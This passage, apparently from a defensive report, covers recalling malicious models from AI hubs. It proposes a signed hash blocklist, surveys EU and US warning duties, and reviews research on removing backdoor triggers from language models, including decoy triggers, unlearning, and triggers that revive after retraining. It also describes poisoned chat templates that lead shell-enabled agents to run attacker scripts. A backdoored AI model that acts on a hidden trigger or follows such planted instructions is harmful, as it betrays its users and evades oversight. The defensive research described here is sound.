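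Announcing a withdrawal without contacting users seems to work much worse. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) describes an investigation by Luccioni, Corry and colleagues into six popular datasets that people kept using after their makers had withdrawn them. The *Guide* attributes this to poor communication and notes that withdrawn data can also remain in other datasets. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a similar finding by Peng and colleagues, that researchers used three withdrawn image datasets hundreds of times in later papers. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites a count of 21 GitHub projects that still used one of the three, MS-Celeb-1M.

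More recent evidence comes from retracted scientific papers. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex, a public index of research, had marked nearly all of the papers as retracted. Some of the later works may have cited a paper to criticise it, but a correct label in a database doesn't stop people from using what it describes.

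People have more reason to delete malware than to stop using a withdrawn dataset, because only the malware endangers their own computers. They may therefore be more likely to act on a warning, if they receive it.

### A worked example

An example with invented shares shows how few people an email might reach. Suppose a malicious model has 1,000 recorded downloads.

| Step | Invented share | Number left |
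|---|---|---|
| Recorded downloads | – | 1,000 |
| Not made by scanners or bots | 60% | 600 |
| Different people, with two downloads each | 50% | 300 |
| Logged in at the time | 40% | 120 |
| Have a working email address | 90% | 108 |
| Act on the email | One third | 36 |

Only 36 of the 300 people (12%) act. The final share is close to the 33.9% that emails from computer scientists achieved in the German trial, but the true figure for malware could be much higher or lower.

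If a better message persuaded two thirds of recipients to act, the number who act would rise to 72. If everyone had been logged in, the original message would have led 90 people to act. Both changes together would bring the total to 180. With these shares, anonymous downloading is the main obstacle, because even a perfect email could help at most 108 people.

A warning in the client seems better than having Hugging Face require an account for every download, which would break many automated systems and reduce the privacy of millions of people to help the few who download malware. Suppose 300 people downloaded a malicious model, and 200 of them loaded it again through an updated client that was online. If 60% of those 200 acted on the warning, it would help 120 people without Hugging Face needing to know who they were.

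### What a recall system would need

Software needs an unambiguous name for a model to warn people about it automatically. Package URLs, a standard way to identify pieces of software, already provide one. For example, an invented model's identifier might be `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/small-chat@` followed by the long code that Hugging Face gives to one version of the repository. Socket's service uses these identifiers.

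Accounts can change their names and copies on other hubs have different ones, so a record should include file hashes as well.

Next, the public advisory databases would have to start accepting models. In April 2026, the copy of OSV's list of supported systems in *osv_db*, a programming library, had 48 entries, including PyPI, npm and Visual Studio Code extensions, but no model hub. OpenSSF says its malware collection accepts only packages from systems that OSV supports, so it can't accept Hugging Face models either. GitHub's malware advisories don't cover any model hub.

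Adding Hugging Face to OSV should not require a new format, because a record could list the identifier of each harmful version of a model. Once OSV accepted Hugging Face, OpenSSF could accept it too, and programs could look up models the way OpenSSF's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* describes for packages.

Companies would also need a list of the models they use. Some tools produce such a list for a product, called an AI bill of materials. According to Dependency-Track's *OSV*, that inventory program uses package URLs to match components with OSV records. It might therefore need only modest changes to handle models.

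The inventory has to name the exact version. In one of Jiang's examples, an inventory listed a model as version "1.0", but Socket returned results for a version identified by a long code. The example doesn't show that the company using the model would have had those same files. A Mir2k user with such an inventory couldn't tell whether their copy had the clean template or the changed one.

Many small projects will never make an inventory, but GitHub could search their code for model names, as Nguyen and colleagues did for public projects. It could then privately alert the owners of projects that name a model found to be malicious.

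The last part is a blocklist in the client, which would work even when a script requested an exact version:

1. A hub confirms that a file is malicious and adds its hash to the list, with a short reason and a link to the advisory.
2. The hub signs the list with a secret key, so that nobody else can change it unnoticed.
3. The client downloads the list once a day and checks the signature and date.
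4. The client compares the list with the files in its cache, including models the user has stopped using.
5. If it finds a match, it refuses to load the file and tells the user what the malware does.

The list would be small. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the hashes of 100,000 malicious files would need 3.2 MB. Checking the whole cache matters because hidden code may have stolen a password the first time the model ran, and the user may never load that model again. The date lets the client detect if an attacker keeps supplying an old list that leaves out the newest malware.

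LM Studio and Ollama could use the same list to check the models they store. No client could rely on this check completely, though, because malware that has already run might switch it off. The malware in the privacy-filter case did something similar when it configured Microsoft Defender to ignore it.

### Objections to a blocklist

False alarms are the most obvious danger. A list based on scanner results would block far more harmless files than malicious ones. The list should include only models that a person has confirmed as malicious, and a second person should check the evidence for popular models. The hub must also be able to correct mistakes quickly. A client that downloads the list daily could still block a harmless model for up to a day after a correction, so users need a way to override the block.

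Some computers, such as those in a hospital or a secure laboratory, are offline for good reasons. The client should keep working on them even when its list is out of date. It could show the list's age and let an administrator install a new copy by hand. These computers would get warnings later than others, but hidden code that needs the internet to send out stolen data is also less dangerous on them.

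Privacy is easier to protect, because the client can download the whole list and compare it with local files. If it asked the hub about each file instead, the hub would learn which models were on every computer, including private ones. The client also doesn't need to report a match, although it could ask whether the user wants to report it to help investigators count the victims.

The hardest objection is that a company able to stop other people's copies of a model from loading could come under pressure to do so for political or commercial reasons. This worry will grow if Nvidia, which has an interest in which models people run, completes its purchase of Hugging Face. Microsoft's mistaken removal of Material Theme shows that errors in even a well-meant system can affect millions of people.

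Several limits would make abuse harder. The client should never delete a file, and the list should cover only malware and deliberately planted triggers, not models that break a licence or produce offensive text. Every entry and the reason for it should be public so that outsiders can challenge it. Users should be able to choose a list from another organisation, such as OpenSSF.

With those limits, a blocklist seems worth building for hidden code and poisoned templates, where investigators can usually prove what a file does. The evidence for learned triggers is often weaker, so the client should at first show a warning and let the model load. Hugging Face could start with the specific malware response for disabled models, which needs no new list and gives the company no new power over files people already have.

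## When the law requires a warning

No EU or US law clearly requires a hub to warn people who downloaded a free model that turned out to be malicious. EU law gives the hub a strong reason to remove the model quickly once somebody reports it, and requires the hub to explain the removal to the uploader. Companies that build a model into a product they sell in the EU have the strictest duties. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report certain attacks within 24 hours and inform their users. An uploader who planted the malware has probably committed a crime, but requiring the uploader to report it would achieve little.

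### What a hub must do in the European Union

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers companies that store or pass on other people's content, including companies based outside the EU if, for example, they have many users there. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* that in July 2026 the European Commission was examining a report that Hugging Face gave access to tools for making sexual abuse images, and that the Commission pointed to this Act.

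The Act deals with "illegal content", meaning anything that breaks EU law or the law of a member country. A model file that steals passwords almost certainly qualifies, because EU countries must make it a crime to deliberately distribute hacking tools. A learned trigger is a harder case, because publishing a model that gives a false answer about the moon landing is not generally illegal, even if the uploader meant to deceive people.

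The Act sets no fixed deadline for a takedown. A hub is not liable for an illegal upload it doesn't know about, provided it acts "expeditiously" once it knows. A hub that waits too long loses this protection, and whether it owes anyone damages then depends on national law. The Act imposes no general duty to look for illegal uploads.

Much therefore depends on when the hub knows about illegal content. Under the adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2022), a report gives the hub this knowledge if a careful company could recognise from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the content is illegal. A report on lqc_model that quoted the reverse-shell command would very likely have met this test, but a report that a model behaves oddly after a certain phrase might not. The hub's reporting system must let the finder explain why the content is illegal, give its exact address,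 add a name and email address, and confirm that the report is accurate to the best of their belief. A finder who emails the hub's security team should include the same four things, so that the hub can't easily argue later that it didn't know.

The hub must confirm that it received the report and tell the finder what it decided. Unless it is a small company, it must give the finder at least six months to challenge the decision free of charge. A researcher in the EU could use this right if a hub left a reported model online, as happened with most of the apps that Gu and colleagues reported. National regulators can also appoint expert organisations as "trusted flaggers", whose reports large platforms must handle first. A security company independent of the hubs could apply and, if appointed, would have a role a little like that of PyPI's trusted researchers.

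When the hub removes a model, disables it, lowers its ranking or suspends the account, it must give the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the rule the uploader broke, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. It should identify the finder only if strictly necessary. The hub must send the statement by the time the restriction starts, if it has the uploader's contact details. Malware is not exempt, but the hub doesn't have to give advance notice, so it can save the files and logs before telling the uploader.

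The Act requires the hub to send the statement to "any affected recipients of the service". Reading this to include people who download models seems strained, because the statement is about a restriction on the uploader's content and how to contest it. But downloaders are also recipients of the service, so someone could argue that the hub owes them an explanation too.

A hub must promptly inform the police or a court authority if it suspects a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. Password theft alone would not normally require a report. Malware disabling a hospital's computers could, and so could a model trained to recommend fatal drug doses when its input contains a certain phrase.

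A mirror's duty depends on how it works. A service that automatically keeps temporary copies to speed up downloads must remove a copy quickly once it knows the original is gone, or it loses its protection from liability. A hub where somebody deliberately uploaded a second copy counts as an ordinary host, and a takedown elsewhere doesn't bind it.

### The marketplace rule

One part of the Act does require a platform to warn people about something they already have. If an online marketplace learns that a trader has used it to sell an illegal product to consumers in the EU, it must notify everyone who bought the product in the previous six months, provided it has their contact details. It must tell them that the product is illegal, who the trader is and how to seek compensation. If it can't contact all the buyers, it must publish the same information on its site.

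This rule doesn't clearly fit free model downloads. It covers platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders, and protects consumers who "purchased" something. Someone who downloads a free model has bought nothing, even if accepting the licence creates a contract. The uploader may be a hobbyist or an anonymous criminal rather than a trader. Many downloaders are companies, which the Act does not count as consumers. A hub that let businesses sell models to the public would be much closer to a marketplace, at least for those sales.

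### Companies that build a model into a product

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. Most of these rules start on 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty already applies, and it covers products that were on the market earlier (Jones Day, 2026).

A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. Under Article 14, an incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems. Hidden code in a model shipped with the product fits this description closely. A learned trigger fits less well, but it could still count if it weakened the product's ability to protect important data or functions.

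The report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware;
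- a final report within one month of the fuller notification for a severe incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability.

A manufacturer counts as aware of an incident once an initial check makes it reasonably certain that the incident happened. An email from a researcher doesn't by itself start the reporting deadline, but the manufacturer must investigate immediately. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the reporting website does not record when the manufacturer became aware, so the manufacturer needs to keep its own evidence of the time.

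The manufacturer must also inform the affected users and, where appropriate, all users. The Act doesn't set a deadline in hours for this. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national response team can inform users itself. When publishing technical details would help attackers, the Commission's draft allows a company to send them only to the customers concerned. Of the rules in this area, this duty to inform users comes closest to a legal duty to warn people who have a malicious model.

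The Act covers only software that users obtain and run on their own systems, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. A company that runs a model on its own servers and offers it through a website is normally outside the Act. Another EU law, NIS 2, may apply instead. It requires certain important companies, including cloud providers, to report significant incidents.

### Whether a model or a hub is covered

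It is unsettled whether a model on its own is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines software as "computer code", which the Commission's draft interprets as instructions that a processor carries out or source code that a programmer writes. A safetensors file contains only numbers, so it doesn't obviously qualify. A repository with a loading script does contain code, and a chat template is a small program. It would be odd for the Act to cover a model because of a 40-line template but not because of the weights that determine its behaviour. The final guidance of July 2026 doesn't settle how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission may address this later.

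Even if a model is software, the Act applies only when somebody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. It doesn't cover a volunteer who shares free, open-source code on a public repository. It is less certain whether it covers a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services. Supplying software free of charge can still be commercial, although the Act is more lenient towards open-source software that its maker doesn't earn money from. To qualify as open source, software must have publicly available source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Many "open" models have licences that forbid certain uses, and it isn't clear what counts as a model's source code, which might be the weights, the training program or even the training data.

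Merely hosting products on an open repository does not count as putting them on the market, according to Sorena AI (2026). Hugging Face is therefore not the manufacturer of the three million models it stores just because it stores them.

Hugging Face may still have duties for software it develops itself, such as the Transformers library. The Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations that support free software meant for commercial use without selling it. Stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents only to the extent that they are involved in developing the software, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026). ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* says this duty starts "once applicable", presumably in December 2027, when the article on stewards takes effect. If attackers were then exploiting a flaw in Transformers,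 Hugging Face might have to report the flaw, but not every malicious model that used it.

From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will also have to report it to whoever maintains that component. This makes sense for accidental flaws, but if the maintainer planted malware, the report would warn the attacker. The Commission's draft exempts components that no longer have a maintainer and those the manufacturer has taken over, but its discussion of this duty doesn't mention hostile maintainers. It would help if the Commission confirmed that a manufacturer can report to the hub instead.

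### Stolen data at a downloader's company

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may require a company that downloaded a malicious model to give its own warnings. The duty applies when a security failure exposes personal data, no matter who caused the failure. The company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell those people without undue delay. A company that only handles data for another business must inform that business, which then decides whether to notify anyone else.

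Suppose hidden code steals an accountant's password for a database of clients' tax records. If the logs show that a stranger opened the database, the accounting firm has to notify the authority and very probably the clients. The firm can't treat missing logs as proof that nobody got in. If it changed the password within minutes and reliable logs show that nobody used it, the firm may reasonably decide that no notice is necessary, but it must record what happened.

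The 72-hour limit may change. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied proposals to amend several digital laws, including the GDPR. The proposals would extend the limit to 96 hours and require notice to the authority only when the risk is high. Companies should keep to 72 hours unless an amendment has taken effect.

Someone who runs a model at home for private use has no duty under the GDPR to tell anyone.

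### The AI Act

The AI Act's incident rules cover some uses of a tampered model, but they don't apply to a model just because it is on a hub. They require the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report serious incidents. These include a death, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, and less time for deaths and the most disruptive incidents.

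These rules could cover a learned trigger that the Cyber Resilience Act might miss. If a recruitment program rejected women whenever a certain phrase appeared in the job advertisement, its provider would probably have to report it as unlawful discrimination, even though no malicious code ran. If a program used the same model only to write advertising slogans, it would not be high-risk and this duty would not apply. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them in the same set of amendments, so the date for a given system may now be later.

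Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Somebody who plants a trigger in such a model doesn't normally take on that duty. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a person who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The "tq" backdoor took 2,000 training examples, which require a tiny fraction of that computing power. It is unclear whether the original developer would have to report harm caused by a stranger's tampered copy.

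### The United States

A hub that ignores a report of malware is at less legal risk in the US than in the EU, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of what its users post. Section 230 also protects websites that remove content in good faith.

Section 230 might not protect a hub that failed to warn its users. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued the owner of a modelling website for not warning members about two men who used the site to find victims. A federal appeals court let the case continue because a warning would not have required the site to remove or edit anyone's posts. The court did not decide whether the owner had a duty to warn. A downloader could try the same argument against a hub, but the hub would have a stronger defence because a malicious model is itself a user's upload. In *Doe*, the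 danger did not come from a post, and the owner had learned about the men from an outside source.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly spread code in order to damage other people's computers, but it doesn't require anyone to warn the victims.

Most notification duties fall on companies that lose data. Every state has a breach notification law. California's counts an email address together with its password as personal information, and since January 2026 it has generally given companies 30 days from discovering a breach to tell affected residents. Securities and Exchange Commission rules adopted in 2023 give listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they decide it is material to investors. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to report major incidents within 72 hours, but only once the federal cybersecurity agency's final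 rule is in effect.

The rest is mostly left to contracts. For example, a business customer can require a software supplier to report a malicious component within a day. Someone who downloads a free model has only the hub's terms, and Hugging Face's terms don't promise a warning.

### One incident, several deadlines

An invented case shows how the EU rules fit together. A Danish company sells Minute, a program that summarises meetings on customers' own computers using a free model from a hub. At 10:00 on a Monday, a researcher tells the company that the model's loading script steals saved passwords, and engineers confirm this at 15:00. At 9:00 on Tuesday, they find that a thief has used an employee's stolen password to open a database of customers' bank details. At 11:00 on Wednesday, a law firm that uses Minute discovers that someone has read its clients' files.

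| Who must act | Whom they must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Minute's maker | ENISA and the national response team | Early warning by Tuesday 15:00, fuller notification by Thursday 15:00, final report within a month of that |
| Minute's maker | Affected users of Minute | No fixed hour, but in good time |
| Minute's maker | Data protection authority | Friday 9:00 |
| Minute's maker | Customers in the database | Without undue delay, since the risk is probably high |
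| Law firm | Data protection authority | Saturday 11:00 |
| Law firm | Clients whose files the thief read | Without undue delay, if the risk is high |
| Hub, after a report | The person who reported the model | Without undue delay |
| Hub, after a takedown | The uploader | By the time the block starts |

Nobody in the table has to tell the hub. Minute's maker could meet every deadline while the model stayed online and infected other people, so it should report the model to the hub on Monday afternoon, even though the law doesn't clearly require it to. The law also doesn't clearly require the hub to warn the other people who downloaded the model.

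If Minute were a website instead of a program that customers install, the first two rows would normally not apply, because the malicious script would run on the company's servers rather than customers' computers. The duties about stolen data would still apply.

### How product recalls differ

The law is much stricter about dangerous physical goods. Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a company that recalls a consumer product must directly notify every affected customer it can identify, without undue delay, using any contact details it already holds. If it can't reach everyone, it must also publish a notice, which may not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". In the United States, a car maker that finds a safety defect must write to the registered owners, normally within 60 days of notifying the regulator.

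It is fair to ask a manufacturer for a full recall, with repairs or refunds, because it chose to sell the product and earned money from it. The same burden would be excessive for a hub that stores a stranger's file for free. But emailing addresses it already has would cost the hub very little, and a victim of password theft needs the warning as urgently as the owner of a faulty heater.

Lawmakers could extend the marketplace rule to cover free downloads, and companies as well as consumers. When a model is confirmed to contain hidden code, the hub would have to contact the downloaders it can identify and publish a notice for everyone else. Lawmakers should remove the six-month limit, because a cached copy can still run a year later. The same duty should apply to a learned trigger only when others can reproduce the harmful behaviour.

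## What someone who has the model should do

Someone who finds a malicious model on their computer needs to know what it has already done there. That depends on whether they have the reported file, whether anyone loaded it or ran a script that came with it, what the program could access, and what they have since built from the model. It makes sense to answer these questions in that order, because an early "no" leaves much less to check.

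### Whether the file ever ran

A search by file hash should cover servers, internal model stores and container images as well as laptops. Anyone who finds a match should stop using the file but not delete it straight away. Cornelißen advises companies to keep it until they have decided whether they need it as evidence. It also helps to record the download date, because the log search can start from that day.

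The advisory should explain what starts the attack. With lqc_model, loading the model was enough. With Open-OSS/privacy-filter, the user had to run a script, and with the Mir2k models, somebody had to run the command they printed. The computer's command history and scheduled job logs can show whether anyone loaded the model or ran the script or command.

Finding no trace of the malware does not prove that it never ran. According to HiddenLayer, the privacy-filter malware launched itself through a scheduled task and deleted the task two seconds later. It also tried to disable the Windows feature that records what programs do. If the computer holds important passwords and nobody can be sure the file never ran, it is safer to assume that it did.

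If nobody loaded or ran the file, the owner has much less to do. Hidden code does nothing until it runs, so it can't have stolen anything. The owner can record the hash, delete every copy and make sure that no scheduled job fetches the model again. HiddenLayer and *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* both give their drastic advice only to people who ran or loaded the files.

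### Cleaning up after hidden code

Malware started by a model may keep running after the model is deleted. Once the ollie program from a Mir2k file is running, a scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes. A thief who has copied a browser cookie can also stay logged in to the victim's accounts after the model and the malware are gone.

The published advisories differ in detail, but together they suggest this order:

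1. Disconnect the computer from the network, and don't log in to anything from it.
2. From a clean device, end all active sessions and replace every credential that the program could reach.
3. Search the network records of all other machines for the attacker's addresses, and block those addresses.
4. Save any evidence, then wipe the computer and reinstall everything.

Cornelißen warns that stopping ollie by hand crashes Windows, because the malware marks itself as critical to the system. Wiping the computer is more reliable than removing the files named in an advisory, because an attacker with remote control could have installed something the researchers never saw.

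The second step usually takes the most work. HiddenLayer's list includes saved passwords, cookies, cloud access keys and the SSH keys for logging in to servers. *Malicious ML Model Report*, an advisory from May 2026 about another model, adds secrets in environment variables, the settings that programs read when they start. Changing a password doesn't always cancel the keys and sessions created with it, so the owner has to revoke those separately. Email accounts and password managers should come first, because a thief who controls them can reset the rest. Nobody can change the recovery phrase of a cryptocurrency wallet, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet made on a clean device.

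lqc_model connected to a rented Amazon server, and Amazon may since have given that address to an innocent customer, so a match in the network search is stronger evidence if it falls within the dates of the attack. Finding no match doesn't clear a laptop that was on a home network at the time. The search would also miss the fake models that sent stolen passwords through Hugging Face's normal upload system, because that traffic looks like ordinary work.

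### Repairing a poisoned template

If the model was only used in a chat window, and nobody ran a command from its answers, the computer is probably fine. The owner can replace the chat template and keep using the weights, provided the weights come from someone trustworthy.

Anyone who has downloaded the model should extract the template from their own copy and compare it with the original developer's. Pillar Security warns in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* that an attacker can make a repository display a clean template while the file contains a poisoned one. After the comparison, Düzgün's gguf-radar can write a clean copy of a GGUF file. Cornelißen had not tested the tool, which was two days old at the time, and recommended reading its code and running it in isolation.

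A clean template doesn't make a stranger's weights safe, though. Somebody who hid a Windows trojan in a model might also have trained a trigger into it. It is simpler to delete the Mir2k and timdedid files and download a similar model from its developer. Rebuilding makes more sense for a derived model whose maker acted in good faith and inherited only the template.

The situation is more serious if the model ran as an agent with access to a shell, the program that carries out typed commands, because the agent may have followed the inserted instruction without anyone noticing. Its command logs should show whether it downloaded or ran anything, and Cornelißen lists the file names to look for. If it ran the attacker's script, the owner should follow the steps for hidden code. With timdedid, wiping the machine is the only good option because the script's purpose is unknown. If the agent ran in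 a temporary container with no passwords or keys, deleting the container may be enough.

Agents that send messages or spend money need a different check. A finished task doesn't show that the agent did nothing harmful, as with the shopping agent that Fogel and colleagues tested, so the owner has to look at what the agent sent and to whom.

### Retiring a model with a learned trigger

The owner of a model with a learned trigger can retire it or try to repair it. Retiring it means going back to the original developer's clean model and repeating any fine-tuning. An owner who has already fine-tuned the model probably still has the data and knows the time and money involved. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) reports training a small Qwen model on 1,000 clean examples in under nine minutes, although a large model would take far longer.

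Retiring is especially easy if the trigger arrived in an adapter, a LoRA correction published separately from the model. In Fu and Gao's tests, the trigger was entirely in the adapter. When they set the adapter's contribution to zero, the attack stopped working and the model behaved like the clean original.

Repair is worth considering when no clean original exists or when retraining costs too much. The results so far are mixed.

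### How well repairs work

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model further on clean data, hoping it forgets the trigger. Luong and Chen tried this in 18 combinations of model, trigger and text-classification task. After ordinary LoRA training, the trigger still worked between 84% and 100% of the time. After full fine-tuning, the range was 9% to 100%, so success on one task does not predict success on another. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained backdoored models on roughly 84 million more tokens of ordinary text, and the triggers still worked. A company therefore has no reason to think its model is clean just because it has fine-tuned it.

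Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually the smallest or least active ones, on the assumption that the trigger depends on weights the model hardly needs for anything else.

In a newer method, the owner trains a decoy trigger that they know into the model, then trains the model to ignore it. If the decoy and the attacker's trigger rely on the same internal mechanism, removing the decoy may disable the attacker's trigger too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with other repairs on Llama 3.1 8B. The attacker's triggers made the model answer harmful requests, and the table shows how often it failed to refuse when the trigger was present.

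| Repair | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| Decoy trigger | 1% | 7% | 2% |

The decoy worked very well, but the researchers knew what the attacker wanted the model to do. A decoy that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a trigger for harmful answers. Someone who doesn't know the attacker's aim would have to guess it or plant several decoys.

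Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested decoys on agents that could delete files or transfer money. Across 115 experiments, planting the decoy alone erased about 56% of the original triggers. Some of the others survived, and some now set off the decoy's action, so a decoy's action should always be harmless. After the researchers also trained the decoy away, the original trigger worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. However, an agent that transfers money on one in 25 triggered requests would count as a success by that measure. Decoys also worked less well in models with several triggers. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that the method failed in search models, where the decoy disappeared but the attacker's trigger remained.

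Unlearning works on a trigger directly, so the owner normally has to know it. One common version, gradient ascent, trains the model to give the attacker's answer less often. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain how this can fail. Suppose a model sorts news into four subjects, and a trigger makes it choose "sport" with 97% probability. Training cuts that to 1%, but the probabilities must still add up to 100%, so the other 96 points may all move to "business". The usual measure counts only "sport", so the unlearning appears to have worked even though the trigger still decides the answer.

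Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. If *p* is the list of probabilities it gives to the possible answers without the trigger, and *q* the list with it, part of the training minimises

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) + KL(*q* ‖ *p*),

where KL measures how far one list is from the other. The sum is zero only when the two lists are identical, so moving the error to another subject doesn't help. The method improved on existing ones in their tests, but they caution that it gives no guarantee for triggers outside the training set.

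Unlearning one trigger sometimes removes others. In the experiments by Bouger and colleagues, training a Llama model to ignore a trigger for German also disabled one for French. Triggers that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when the researchers removed triggers of other types. Each trigger was three unusual words, so the effect may be weaker for triggers that look less alike.

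Merging can also repair a backdoored model by diluting the backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) merges the suspect model with a clean one trained for this purpose on a small dataset. But the backdoor may need heavy dilution. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), a trigger still worked more than 87% of the time after a merge of two or three models, and its success rate fell to zero only when many more were merged.

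### Triggers that only seemed to be gone

Fu and Gao studied a repair that finds the direction in which the trigger shifts the model's internal signals and removes that direction from the adapter. On a small Qwen model, this cut the trigger's success rate from 60% to zero in under five seconds. But after they trained the repaired model for one pass on five poisoned examples, the trigger worked 100% of the time, while a clean model given the same training still ignored it. With most of the other published repairs they tried, the trigger's success rate rebounded to between 92% and 100%.

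A repaired trigger comes back only if somebody trains the model on poisoned examples again. After a second pass, the clean model also obeyed the trigger every time, so an attacker who controls the training data hardly needs what remains of the old backdoor. The experiment is more useful for showing that the repair had blocked the trigger's usual route but left most of the learned behaviour in place.

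Other kinds of model show the same pattern. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that 50 poisoned examples were enough to revive triggers after pruning-type repairs. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested repairs to image models in a similar way and judged most of them superficial.

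### What would justify keeping the model

The published tests are often too small for a decision about a real product. If a trigger works with probability *q*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent tests is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

A trigger that works 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never working in 99 test prompts, the number used in Iwahana and colleagues' experiment. An attacker who could try it 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a success rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 prompts.

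A company could reasonably keep a repaired model if it knows the trigger and the model meets all of these conditions:

- In about 3,000 varied prompts, adding the trigger never produces the attacker's behaviour and changes the answers no more than it does in a clean model.
- Shortened, misspelled and reordered versions of the trigger also have no effect.
- The company has tested the exact file it will use. Egashira, Staab and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap*, showed that an attack which appears only after compression works on GGUF files too.
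- A copy trained on a few poisoned examples relearns the trigger no faster than a clean model does.

Two of these tests need a clean model for comparison, and a company that has a suitable one should usually switch to it. Passing the tests doesn't rule out triggers that nobody has reported. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that one model can hold several triggers that survive further fine-tuning. A repaired model is therefore a poor choice for an agent that can run commands or spend money. If nobody knows the trigger, no current test is good enough to justify keeping the model for important work.

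### Checking what the model has produced

Replacing the model doesn't correct the work it has already done. If the company knows the trigger and has saved the model's inputs, it can search them for the trigger and check the answers to those inputs first. Without knowing the trigger, it has to start where a bad answer would do the most harm.

For code, that means the parts that handle logins, payments or outside data, and any packages the model chose. Someone who did not work on the original code should review them, because a planted flaw may look like an ordinary mistake. For decisions, such as which job applicants to interview, the company can run the saved inputs through a clean model and have someone review the cases where its decisions differ from the original ones. An odd phrase or a sender that those cases share may be the trigger.

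Text that the model wrote as training data for other models is harder to judge. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They had it write sequences of numbers and trained a second model on those. The numbers contained no names or French, so searching them for the trigger would have found nothing. The second model still answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name.

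A backdoor is far from certain to pass to a second model trained on the first one's output. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a trigger for refusals did not pass to the second model, and cites earlier work in which hidden traits passed only between models with the same base. But *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that an attacker can make a trigger that does pass by building it from common words. A company that trained another model on the suspect text should retrain that model without the text if the two models share a base. If they don't, testing the second model for the known trigger is probably enough.

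If the company has published models derived from the affected one, it should take those down too. It should stop the downloads but leave a notice on the page, because quietly replacing the files would hide the problem from people who have the old version. If hidden code ran on the computer it uploads models from, the company also has to replace its upload key and check that nobody has changed its other repositories.

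### Whom to warn

A company that passed the model on is now in the same position as the hub, except that it often knows its users. It should warn:

- colleagues who share the cache or the server;
- customers who run a product with the model inside;
- people who downloaded its derived models, including anyone who merged one into their own, since *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes that one compromised component is enough to backdoor a merged model;
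- the owners of any system that a stolen key could open;
- the hub, if a copy is still available anywhere.

The message should name the affected versions and dates, and say whether the danger is to the computer, the model's answers or both. The sender shouldn't use an account that the thief may control. If personal data was stolen, legal duties and deadlines also apply.

### A worked example

Suppose an insurance company finds a model file in its cache whose hash appears in an advisory published on 5 December. According to the advisory, the file is a pickle with hidden code that steals access keys. An engineer loaded the file on a workstation on 1 October and fine-tuned the model on a training server the next day, using 8,000 old claims. The fine-tuned model has sorted new claims into "pay" and "investigate" since 5 October.

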